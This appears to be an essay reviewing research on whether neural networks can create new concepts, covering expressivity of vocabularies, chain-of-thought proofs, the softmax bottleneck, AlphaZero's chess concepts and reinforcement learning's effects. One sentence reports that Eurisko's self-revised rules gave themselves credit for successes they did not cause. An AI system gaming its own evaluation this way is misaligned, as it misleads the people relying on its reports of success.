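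Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, disputed the common view that neural networks work by interpolating. They argued that when data have more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. The reason, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary. In a 100-dimensional cube, an inner cube 90 percent as wide contains about 0.003 percent of the volume ($0.9^{100}$).

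So the claim that networks only interpolate is false in the geometric sense. But this gives little support to optimism about deep learning, because by that definition even recognizing a new photograph of a cat counts as extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues sensibly concluded that the definition is a doubtful guide to how well a system generalizes.

Ord's flat subspaces have the same problem. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that when there are fewer examples than dimensions, all the examples lie in a subspace that will almost never contain a new point. A color photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so a network trained on 1,000 such photographs would have to hyperpolate for nearly every new one. With 50,000 photographs, the affine hull would almost certainly fill the whole space and hyperpolation would be impossible, even though the network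 would be no less creative. Ord suggests measuring from the curved surface near which natural data lie, which is an improvement, but the answer then depends on where one draws the surface.

### Creating concepts and judging them

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) describe the missing ability as creating concepts. They argue that current systems search very well using the concepts people have given them, but rarely decide for themselves when they need a new one. They call this the vocabulary gap. By "vocabulary" they mean a stock of concepts, not a list of tokens, and they note that a new concept can be an old word with a new, stable meaning. Giving a model more tokens would therefore not narrow the gap.

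They also define when a new concept is useful. In simpler notation than theirs, let $S(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to a task $f$ that a search with a fixed budget can find in the existing language, or infinity if the search finds none. Let $S'(f)$ be the same length once the language includes the new concept, and let $D$ be the length of the concept's definition. For a family of tasks $F$, the concept must first repay its cost:

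$$D + \sum_{f \in F} S'(f) < \sum_{f \in F} S(f)$$

The length of its definition plus all the new solutions must be less than the length of all the old solutions. The concept must also bring some tasks within reach:

$$S(f) = \infty \quad \text{but} \quad S'(f) < \infty \qquad \text{for some } f \in F$$

The word "prime" is a simple example. It replaces the 12-word phrase "whole number greater than 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself". Counting the definition, using "prime" once takes 13 words instead of 12, but using it twice takes 14 instead of 24. Shorter solutions are also easier to find. Suppose a program tries every string of words in a 100-word language. A 17-word solution that mentions primes once is one of $10^{34}$ candidates. Adding "prime" to the language shortens the solution to 6 words, so there are only about $10^{12}$ candidates.

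The conditions have a flaw as written. If one task could not be solved before, the total on the right of the first condition is infinite, so any concept that makes every task solvable passes, even if it shortens nothing else. If one task still cannot be solved with the new concept, both totals are infinite and the concept fails, however useful it is. Applying the first condition only to tasks that were already solvable would fix this.

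Cao and Yang measure the length of a concept's definition in the old language, so a concept can pass their test only if the old language can define it, as ordinary words can define "prime". Under their formal account, useful new concepts are therefore recombinations, and the vocabulary gap is the difficulty of choosing which of the endless possible definitions to name, keep and use again, not an inability to leave Heninger's span.

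Machines already create concepts on a small scale. DreamCoder, a program that Cao and Yang discuss, solves programming tasks, turns pieces of code that recur in its solutions into reusable functions, and uses those functions to solve later tasks. Cao and Yang accept this as a limited form of concept creation, but they stress that people supply the tasks, the formal language and the test of success.

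To show what is missing, they imagine a model that has never encountered mathematics and sees five apples, seven chairs and three people. They say no current system would form the concept of number from this and keep it for later use, but they cite no experiment. In 2019 a team in Tübingen found that a network trained only to name objects in photographs had developed units that responded to particular numbers of items. This is a step towards a concept of number, although the network had no way to store the idea and apply it elsewhere.

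Even a system that could create concepts freely would have to decide which ones to keep, a difficulty Cao and Yang call the verifier gap. In its milder form, a good test exists but is slow or expensive, like a clinical trial of a drug. In its harder form, no existing test can measure the concept's value, because the concept will be useful for problems that nobody can yet state. They argue that entropy mattered because of the theories and technologies it later made possible, and that no earlier measure of success would have revealed its value. They point out that AI has made discoveries fastest where checking is automatic and takes few resources, as in code and formal proof.

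Letting a system write its own tests is also risky. Eurisko, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could revise its own rules for judging what was interesting, and some of the rules began assigning themselves credit for successes they hadn't caused.

The verifier gap is the most convincing part of these arguments, but people have it too. Saccheri had the theorems of another geometry and misjudged them. In 1545 Gerolamo Cardano multiplied two numbers that contained the square root of −15, got a correct answer, and called the result as subtle as it was useless. Later mathematicians found that such numbers were needed to solve ordinary cubic equations. Cao and Yang say that scientists cope with this as a community, with many researchers pursuing ideas that have no obvious use until the community discovers which ones matter. If so, whole communities close the gap over long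 periods, which is a very high standard for a single AI system. A large group of AI agents with a shared memory would be a fairer comparison.

### General relativity without an error to correct

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses Einstein's theory of gravity to argue that some discoveries begin with a step that data can't prompt. When Einstein began, Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Experiments had shown that a body's resistance to acceleration matches its response to gravity to about one part in a billion. The only known discrepancy was in Mercury's orbit, which drifted by an unexplained hundredth of a degree per century. Astronomers attributed this to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy thinks such a system might well have kept the imaginary planet, since curved space makes the theory more complicated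 before making it simpler.

Einstein began with the thought, in 1907, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. A physicist in a closed box speeding up through empty space would also see dropped objects hit the floor as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity were locally the same thing. Zahavy calls this step abduction, or inventing an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and are quickly mastering deduction (deriving consequences from premises), but are "structurally incapable" of abduction because they have no bodily experience to help them imagine the fall.

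Zahavy concedes that a language model that started with Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and that it might have found the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann for two years after 1913. Zahavy also concedes that a model could plausibly detect contradictions between existing theories, much as it detects bugs in code. This last concession weakens the claim that Einstein had no error signal. Einstein had to resolve a contradiction between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance, and special relativity, which allows no influence to travel faster than light. He also had to explain a suspicious coincidence, the exact match between inertial and gravitational mass. He could recognize both problems without new measurements.

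Zahavy also says that the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have hidden rules and few examples, already test the explanatory half of the jump. If so, the structure of reasoning models doesn't rule out abduction, since these models now solve most of the puzzles. But finding a rule for colored grids is much easier than finding one for gravity.

This leaves the other half of the argument, the imagined experience that raised the question. Zahavy quotes Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. In the same letter, to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, Einstein described working with images, some of them muscular, and called "combinatory play" with these elements the essential feature of productive thought. The letter supports Zahavy's view that the materials weren't verbal, but it also supports the view that invention is combination.

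Zahavy's remedy is an interactive world model, in which an AI could cut the elevator cable and observe the result. Such models are also neural networks trained by gradient descent. Even if Zahavy is entirely right, the limit applies to systems that learn mainly from text and does not support Heninger's claim about all neural networks. Zahavy also restricts the proposal to the physical sciences. Hyperbolic geometry, for example, came from changing an axiom and required no imagined physical experiment.

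### Whether creativity is more than skilled combination

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of AI, considers creating concepts central to general intelligence. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he uses "AGI" to mean something that can affect the world as greatly as humanity has, and in the same way, by figuring out how to figure things out. This requires far more than matching people at most intellectual tasks.

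In a written dialogue, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes ideas that a thinker originates, which needn't be new to the world, from ideas that a thinker copies. He argues that a child works out what a chair is largely alone and then attaches the word "chair" to the result, whereas a language model gets the concept from people who already have it. He compares each new idea to another dimension, and expects progress along existing dimensions to run out. In his example, going from two horses to four and then eight doesn't lead to a carriage that can pull a skyscraper. The more powerful vehicles that came later needed other inventions.

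*Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty*, which he wrote in January 2023, separates ideas that fit into an existing way of thinking, such as adding a word to a language, from ideas that change the whole of it, such as changing the language's grammar. He thinks most so-called new ideas fit in, so a system could produce a steady flow of them and still lack what he cares about.

His opponent in the dialogue replied that language models are already a little creative. A model trained only on examples of an unnamed function's inputs and outputs can sometimes write the function's code, which was not in the training data. Benson-Tilsen answered that such a model merely attaches a name to elements it already had. His opponent compared this to a "god of the gaps" argument, in which the essential ingredient is always whatever machines haven't done yet. The complaint is partly fair, because almost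 any success, including Einstein's, can be redescribed as the use of existing elements.

A commenter on *Views on when AGI comes* went further and argued that creativity is mostly combining concepts. On this view, very smart people handle more complexity at once, have better building blocks (including blocks for making other blocks), and search more efficiently for the useful ones. Benson-Tilsen replied that we can learn little about intelligence from differences between adults, because nearly all of it is already present in any child constructing a world.

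But one of his own examples fits the commenter's view rather well. He says a short script could define endless kinds of topological space (a very general mathematical notion of space) by requiring any subset with one property to have another. With a list of 1,000 properties, it would produce about a million definitions, and he guesses that some would be new and useful. He rightly wouldn't be impressed, since the script has no way to pick those out. Generating new combinations is easy, and intelligence is needed to choose among them. That choice poses much the same difficulty as Cao and Yang's verifier gap.

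Benson-Tilsen also proposed a test in which researchers would remove everything about angular momentum from a model's training data, give the model some examples and time to think, and see whether it could answer questions about the subject. A commenter expected a reasoning model to notice that the same quantity recurred across different problems and to build the concept from there. On reflection, Benson-Tilsen called the example underspecified and confused. Physicists had worked on angular momentum in detail long before anyone defined the cross product, the operation textbooks now use to express it, so it was unclear what the researchers should delete. He came to think that most concepts are "smeared out" over intellectual history in this way.

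If that is right, people usually reach a new concept through partial versions, each modestly different from what they already had, and there may be no clear point where combination stops and creation begins. Benson-Tilsen has since granted that AI systems may form their own concepts in an impoverished way, but he would still be surprised to see them produce many concepts as interesting and useful as people's. His claim no longer depends on whether networks recombine, but on how often they succeed and how good the results are, which experiments can measure.

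## What a finite set of outputs can express and cause

A fixed vocabulary can express almost everything that people can write down. Mathematics can largely settle which texts and calculations such a vocabulary allows, but only experiments can show how often a network comes up with good ideas. More important limits come from how a network produces its outputs and from what training can find.

### Counting the possible texts

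GPT-3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so one token carries at most $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits of information. If a chess network chooses from 4,672 conceivable moves, each move carries up to 12.2 bits, which isn't much less. The main difference is that a series of tokens can be a contract or a computer program, while a series of chess moves can only be a game of chess.

The number of possible texts grows very quickly with length. For 1,000 tokens, or about 750 English words, it is

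$$50{,}257^{1000} \approx 10^{4701}$$

Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the refitted scaling formula implies that even a perfect predictor would have about 2.6 bits of uncertainty per token, which leaves around $10^{789}$ plausible texts of that length. For comparison, the observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. A two-symbol vocabulary could encode all the same texts at about 16 times the length.

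One can also count the possible models. A model that always picks the most probable token amounts to a table with one next token for every context. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and contexts of up to two tokens. The contexts are the empty one, A, B, AA, AB, BA and BB. Each of the seven has two possible answers, so there are $2^7 = 128$ models. With $V$ tokens and contexts of up to $C$ tokens, the number is

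$$V^{\,1 + V + V^2 + \dots + V^C}$$

For GPT-3, with its context of 2,048 tokens, the number of possible tables that assign a next token to every full context is the vocabulary size raised to a power with 9,629 digits. One of these tables continues the words "Here is a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis" with a correct proof.

GPT-3 could implement only a negligible fraction of these tables, because its 175 billion weights, at 16 bits each, have about $10^{843\text{ billion}}$ possible settings. The number of tables therefore measures how much behavior the vocabulary permits, but not whether a network of a given size can produce a particular behavior.

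A finite vocabulary does have one absolute limit, because nearly all real numbers have no description in any language. Someone could in principle list every finite text in order of length, but no list can contain every real number. Human mathematicians also write with a finite set of symbols, so they have the same limit.

### New words from old tokens

A new idea may need a word that isn't in a model's vocabulary. GPT-3's vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, plus 50,000 longer strings and a marker for the end of a text. With the bytes alone, the model can spell any word in any script, including words nobody has coined yet. It could also write out a sound file as hexadecimal digits, although a one-megabyte file would take two million of them.

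A text can define a new word and then rely on its meaning, without a new token or any change to the model's weights. Suppose the text defines a "florp" as a whole number with exactly three divisors. When "florp" appears again, attention brings information from the definition into the vectors at that position. The model can then work out that 49 is a florp, because its divisors are 1, 7 and 49, and that 50 isn't. The model can use the definition as long as it stays in the input, or longer if developers train the model on the text.

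Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, did this with a whole notation. They needed 262 symbols that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had never used in that way, so they spelled each as a pair of existing tokens. A prompt defined the symbols with 2,027 rules for what to write after each combination of them, and the model applied every rule correctly.

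Byrnes's linear algebra example is harder because each definition depends on understanding the earlier ones. But this is a learning problem, which a larger vocabulary wouldn't solve.

### What intermediate steps add

A transformer that answers immediately puts every problem through the same number of layers, however long the problem is, which limits what it can solve. For example, finding the final order of five different cups in a row after a long list of swaps seems to require following the swaps one after another. Theorists widely believe that no fixed number of layers can do this for lists of every length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can do it if it writes intermediate steps. It can write the order after each swap, so that every step needs only the latest order and the next swap.

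Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for arithmetic. If a standard conjecture about parallel computing is true, a network with a fixed number of layers that answers directly must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression. But five layers of fixed width are enough if the network rewrites the expression one operation at a time:

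$$((3+4)\times 2-5)\times 3 \;\to\; (7\times 2-5)\times 3 \;\to\; (14-5)\times 3 \;\to\; 9\times 3 \;\to\; 27$$

The proof uses remainders after division by a fixed prime, so every number is a single token. Writing out the steps helps because each one sends the calculation through all the layers again. In experiments on this and three other tasks, models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60 percent. Models trained on worked solutions learned the procedure and could apply it to longer problems than they had seen.

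Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power a given number of steps adds for an input of length $n$:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a fixed number of parallel rounds can handle |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at most |
| About $n$ | Anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one pass, such as tracking the cups |
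| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results assume an idealized form of attention, a small change to how the network rescales its vectors, and numerical precision that increases slowly with length. They show that suitable weights exist for such a network.

A transformer with no limit on steps can imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any algorithm. A Turing machine reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of rules. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) how generated text can replace the tape. The tokens record what the machine wrote at each step and which way it moved. To find the current symbol, the transformer adds up all the moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there,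 and reads what it wrote then.

Turing machines also have a fixed set of possible actions, which can be very small. Schuurmans and colleagues used one with 15 internal states and 2 symbols. At each step it writes a symbol, moves left or right, and enters a new state, so there are $2 \times 2 \times 15 = 60$ possible actions. With enough tape, this machine can run any algorithm. A small action space therefore doesn't by itself limit what a system can compute, as long as the system can take many steps and store the results.

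Schuurmans and colleagues proved that Gemini 1.5 Pro could run this machine, encoded as 2,027 rules, without any change to its weights. A loop gives the model two neighboring symbols from a string, adds the model's answer to the end of the string, and moves forward one symbol. The model always writes its most probable token. The proof assumes that the string can grow without limit. It also depends on the loop putting each answer at the end of the string, whereas a language model normally continues from the text it has just read. The string gets longer only because sixteen of the rules add two symbols instead of one.

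Computing this way is extremely slow. When the string has 100 symbols, moving the machine one place to the right takes 980,400 calls to the model. Universality is also a weak requirement. Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that, with the same kind of loop, a table of which symbols follow which short sequences can imitate any Turing machine, though nobody would expect such a table to make discoveries by itself.

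In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) argue for a different limit, that no fixed architecture can generate truly irreducible information. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A program that gets no input can't generate much more of this complexity than it started with. However, they apply the limit to all physical systems, which would include brains. The limit also allows major discoveries. A short program can list all possible proofs in order of length and stop at the first one that proves the Riemann hypothesis, so even a proof millions of lines long has low complexity.

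### Turning text into effects

The effects of a text depend on who or what receives it. In his last years, Stephen Hawking wrote by twitching a cheek muscle to select letters and words on a screen. With little more than an on-off switch, he managed only a word or two a minute. He could still express complex ideas, because a computer turned the twitches into text that other physicists could read.

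Code greatly expands what a model can do with text. A program of a few dozen tokens can print a million digits of pi. A language model with no audio output can write a program that calculates a sound wave, which a computer can then play. A program can also do things that the network does badly, such as exact arithmetic with very long numbers. The program's results return to the model as new input, so the model can use facts that were in neither its weights nor its original prompt.

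Laboratories can turn text into physical objects. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used a model called Evo, which writes DNA in its four-letter alphabet, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. When no machine is available, a model can use the same tokens as any other text to write instructions for a person, such as an order to a supplier or a request to a technician.

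New tools can therefore give an old model effects that its designers never planned for, contrary to what Sublime claimed. If someone connects a telescope to the internet and writes a manual for it, a model trained years earlier may be able to operate it by reading the manual. The receivers of a model's outputs still limit what it can do, just as they limit a person working at a keyboard. A program may reject a command, an experiment may take months, and a message has no effect if nobody reads it.

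### The softmax bottleneck

The vocabulary is wide, but the network has to reach it through something much narrower, the vector $h$ that it multiplies by the unembedding matrix $U$ to get the scores. If $h$ has $d$ numbers, and $H$ contains the vectors for many different contexts, one per row, then all the scores together are

$$Z = HU^{\top}, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Z) \le d$$

The rank is the number of independent patterns of scores needed to produce all the others by scaling and adding. A model with 768 numbers in its vector has at most 768 independent patterns for its 50,257 tokens. Yang, Dai and colleagues proved in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) that if the true probabilities of a language need many more patterns than the vector has numbers, no choice of weights can match them in every context.

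For example, suppose $d = 1$ and three tokens have the rows −1, 0 and 1. The third token scores highest when $h$ is positive, and the first scores highest when $h$ is negative. The middle token always scores 0, so it can never have the highest score alone, whatever value of $h$ the rest of the network computes.

With $d = 2$, any token can get the highest score if the rows are arranged around a circle, because a vector that points at a row gives that row the highest score. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, however large the vocabulary is. Some combinations of scores are still impossible. For example, two tokens can't tie for the highest score if a third lies between them on the circle, because a vector that gives both a high score gives the middle one a higher score. Such conflicts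 are much rarer in real models, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Yang, Dai and colleagues suspected that natural language needs far more patterns than models have. They calculated several softmax distributions and averaged the probabilities, which avoids the limit because the averaging comes after the exponential. On a standard collection of news text, this reduced perplexity, the effective number of equally likely next words, from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer weights.

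Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the suspicion directly. Izzo counted which tokens followed about 84,000 strings in the training data of a family of open models, then looked for the best approximation of those counts that used only 2,560 patterns. It matched the counts far better than even the largest trained model in the family did, so the bottleneck wasn't what limited those models on that sample. But the sample was tiny compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions a model makes in training, and the fit might get worse with more strings. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites other studies in which the bottleneck did partly limit models. At worst, the bottleneck distorts some of the probabilities without making any text impossible to produce.

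### Reasoning in vectors

Much more information is lost when a program picks a token. GPT-3's final vector has 12,288 numbers, which take up 196,608 bits at 16 bits each, while the chosen token carries at most 15.6 bits. Some of this loss doesn't matter, because much of the vector may be useless and later steps can still use the internal vectors for earlier positions. But the last layer's results can return to the first layer only as a token.

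Suppose a model working through a maze gives "left" a probability of 60 percent and "right" 40 percent. It has to write one of the two words and continue from there. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced a method called Coconut, which skips the choice and feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input. Because the chain of reasoning no longer contains choices between words, gradient descent can adjust all of it at once. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that these vectors can hold several lines of reasoning at the same time, so a model can explore both branches of the maze.

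*LEPO* (2026) describes a version that stays closer to the vocabulary. It keeps the probability $z_k$ of every token and feeds back the weighted average of the tokens' input vectors $e_k$:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{V} z_k e_k$$

In the maze, this is 0.6 times the vector for "left" plus 0.4 times the vector for "right". *MUX* (2026) trains each vector to represent a whole stretch of written reasoning.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a network repeatedly processing its own internal vectors can do any deterministic calculation that written steps allow, in the same number of rounds. Another proof shows that it can also do calculations that written steps can't when the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

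In practice, these models are difficult to train. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) therefore returns to discrete symbols and adds tokens to the vocabulary to represent reasoning steps. Writing a discrete symbol such as "7" also removes any small errors in the vector that led to it, whereas feeding the vector straight back into the network preserves them. Digital recordings have the same advantage over analog ones.

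A model that reasons in vectors would still be a neural network trained by gradient descent, so it would extend current techniques, but its final answer would have to be in tokens. Einstein, who worked largely in images, similarly had to publish in words and equations.

### Fast movement

Robots that move quickly need a lot of outputs every second. An arm with seven controls that updates 50 times a second needs 350 numbers a second, which means 350 tokens a second if each number is a token. Precision alone is easier to get. Dividing a range of one meter into 256 steps gives steps of about 4 millimeters, and a second token can divide each step into 256 smaller ones, although every extra token takes time.

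*FAST* (2025) reports that simply dividing each control into numbered steps works poorly at high frequencies. One likely reason is that successive positions are nearly identical, so a model can do well in training just by repeating the last one. The paper proposes compressing a stretch of movement before writing it as tokens, much as an image file stores a photograph without listing every pixel. *FASTer* (2025) describes the remaining trade-off between reproducing the movement accurately and producing it quickly, and uses a network that learns how to compress.

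The hard part of producing a smooth signal from a finite set of outputs is switching between them fast enough. A compact disc uses only 65,536 levels of sound, but it switches between them 44,100 times a second, so the music sounds continuous. A large model doesn't have to work that fast, because it can leave the details to a smaller network or write a control program for an ordinary processor to run.

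### Expressible and findable

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle a language model has some chance of writing any text of 1,000 tokens. If a conjecture has a proof that short, the model could write it by luck. But a computer that had checked a billion billion texts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$ of the $10^{4701}$ possible texts. So the fact that a text is among the possible outputs is almost no evidence that a network will find it.

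The same is true of weights. Godey and Artzi made up a language called SpamLang, in which every text consists of one repeated symbol. A person could set a transformer's weights by hand to predict it almost perfectly, but they trained a transformer with 106 million weights, not counting its token tables, on 41 million tokens of SpamLang. With a vocabulary of 16,384 symbols, it learned to repeat the first symbol. With 131,072, it produced a jumble, although each symbol appeared about 300 times during training. No learning rate they tried fixed this.

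Godey and Artzi blame the way corrections travel back through the network. Training computes a correction to the score of every token in the vocabulary, but these corrections must all pass through the much shorter vector $h$ to reach the other layers. In several families of language models, the lost part is 95 to 99 percent as long as the whole correction. The loss is slightly less severe than this suggests, because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, the surviving part is still 14 to 31 percent as long as the original.

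They also trained models with 2 billion weights that differed only in the width of this passage. With a width of 4,096, the model needed only 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with a width of 32 reached after 11 billion. No serious language model is as narrow as 32, and test scores differed little between widths of 2,048 and 4,096. Still, the experiments suggest that the output layer may restrict what a network learns more than what it can write. In SpamLang, adding possible outputs made the problem worse.

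Schuurmans and colleagues point out that proofs about what transformers can compute usually show that suitable weights exist without showing whether training could find them. They also conjecture that almost any language model with random weights is already a universal computer. If they are right, a network that prints only noise has the same theoretical computing power as one that can do research.

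The networks that Feng and colleagues trained found the right procedure, but they learned from worked solutions, which nobody can supply for an unsolved problem. Reinforcement learning works without them only if the model is sometimes right, as the believer in Patel's debate assumed. A model that writes a correct solution once in $10^{30}$ attempts will almost certainly never be rewarded. Developers can improve the odds by starting with easier problems, rewarding partial progress or adding a search procedure.

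## Whether trained networks have produced new ideas

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so it can't have copied its ideas from people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). AlphaZero outputs only moves and an estimate of who is winning, so the experiment also tests whether a small, fixed set of outputs can convey a new idea.

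### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector $v$. To find one, they took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that the search explored and rejected. Let $z_t^{+}$ be the network's internal vector after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ the one after $t$ moves of a rejected line. They looked for the vector whose entries have the smallest total size and which satisfies

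$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t$$

Such a vector picks out something that the preferred line has more of at every move, such as room for the pieces to maneuver. (A vector of zeros also satisfies the condition, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides.)

Many of these vectors represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished version on fewer than 20 percent of the relevant positions. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. It learned much faster than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the vectors.

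To find the new concepts, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions that the internal vectors spanned. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could reconstruct it better than the grandmasters' could, which removed another 27.1 percent. The comparison somewhat favors AlphaZero because the network developed its vectors while playing its own kind of chess.

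Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
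| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One of the ideas involves a queen sacrifice. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a Black pawn could advance and attack it, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. The sacrifice worked only because the pawn's advance had weakened the defenses around Black's king.

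The grandmasters saw only positions and sequences of moves, without any vectors or descriptions of concepts, and that was enough for them to pick up at least some of the ideas. But the researchers had to look inside the network to decide which positions to show.

Each element of the queen sacrifice is familiar, so Heninger could call it a recombination, like the h-pawn advances. Schut and colleagues anticipated this objection. They point out that describing a concept in words makes it resemble existing ones, because words stand for existing ideas. This is one reason they measured novelty with vectors.

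The evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts is modest, because only four took part and no comparison group studied random positions, as some of the student networks did. The grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error is 0.12, but with those results it would be at least about 0.32 if each concept counts once. At 0.32, the gain would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

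A different chess network similarly departs from human concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tried to detect concepts such as control of the center in the internal vectors of a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Their accuracy reached 85 percent in the early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people don't have, or just discard information that isn't needed to choose a move.

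### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

A language model starts from human text, so it is harder to tell where its abilities come from. Reinforcement learning might give it new ones, or might only make it use the old ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this training using a measure called pass@k. A model attempts each problem $k$ times, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

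$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@256 of 92 percent.

Suppose that a base model, which has only been pretrained, has a 1 percent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it always solves one and never solves the other. Average pass@1 rises from 1 to 50 percent, but average pass@256 falls from 92 to 50 percent. Yue and colleagues found a pattern like this in mathematics, code and questions about images. On one mathematics test, pass@128 was about 9 percentage points higher for a base model with 32 billion weights than for its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while pass@256 kept falling.

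Yue and colleagues read a base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a school mathematics test and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' scores. The base model also gave fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote. By contrast, a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model (a method called distillation) solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts.

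This is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning, at the scale studied, mostly sharpens existing abilities. But sharpening could still let a model find proofs that nobody has seen before, even if training adds no new kind of step. If a model's accuracy on each step of a 20-step proof rises from 50 to 95 percent, its chance of finding the whole proof rises from about one in a million to more than one in three.

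Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why training stalls on the hardest problems. A common method has the model make several attempts at a problem and calculates how much better or worse each one did than the average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for one attempt, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, with a tiny constant added in practice to avoid division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and every $A_i$ is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai and colleagues therefore picked 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability, including 10 that it couldn't solve in 256 attempts, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions before continuing with reinforcement learning. After three rounds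 of this, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, did this without a teacher. They wrote new puzzles based on the mechanics of *Manufactoria*, a browser game from 2010, and required solutions in a programming language they had invented, which no model could have seen before. In one family of puzzles, the program has to recognize tapes that contain a particular sequence of colors. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues first rewarded it for each test its program passed, and then only for passing all of them. Its success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent.

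The starting score of zero doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability. With 100 test puzzles, a model that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts would score zero more than a quarter of the time. Still, by Yue and colleagues' own measure, the base model could not solve these puzzles. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities on puzzles where it started out poor. In that 2025 project, NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer than usual.

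### Combining skills and finding strategies

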